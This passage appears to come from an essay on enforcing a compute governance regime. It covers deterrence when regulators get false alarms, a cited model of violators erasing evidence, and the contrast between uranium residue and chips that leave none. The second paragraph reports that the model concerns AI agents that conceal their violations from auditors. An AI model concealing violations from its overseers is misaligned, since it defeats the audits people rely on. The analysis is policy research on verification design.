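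Deterrence weakens when a regulator can't tell true alarms from false ones. If the regulator punishes every company that sets off an alarm, then with 26 checks a year at 90/5, an honest company has a 74% chance of being punished, and a company that cheats in one period has a 97% chance. Cheating adds only 24 percentage points to the company's existing risk. If the company keeps its gain from cheating, the penalty would have to be more than 4.2 times that gain to deter it, compared with 1.1 times if follow-up could reliably identify the real violation. Dismissing most alarms also weakens deterrence, because a company that cheats can expect its alarm to be dismissed too.

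Deterrence fails more completely when violators can erase the evidence. Gans and Holden show that if a violator gains more from the violation than they lose by erasing the evidence, no penalty or audit frequency will deter every violator. Their model concerns AI agents, but they consider the same mechanisms relevant to people. More auditing can lower the share of remaining violators who are caught, because those violators put more effort into concealment. The remedies are to make concealment harder or to reduce what a violator can gain.

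A uranium enrichment plant can hardly avoid releasing tiny particles, and inspectors who swab its surfaces can learn whether it has secretly made highly enriched uranium, according to an analysis by Marvin Miller quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Miller regards this as a significant deterrent. A chip leaves no such residue, so a compute regime has to create its own evidence, with hashes that the verifier holds, meters that the operator can't alter and invoices in another company's files.
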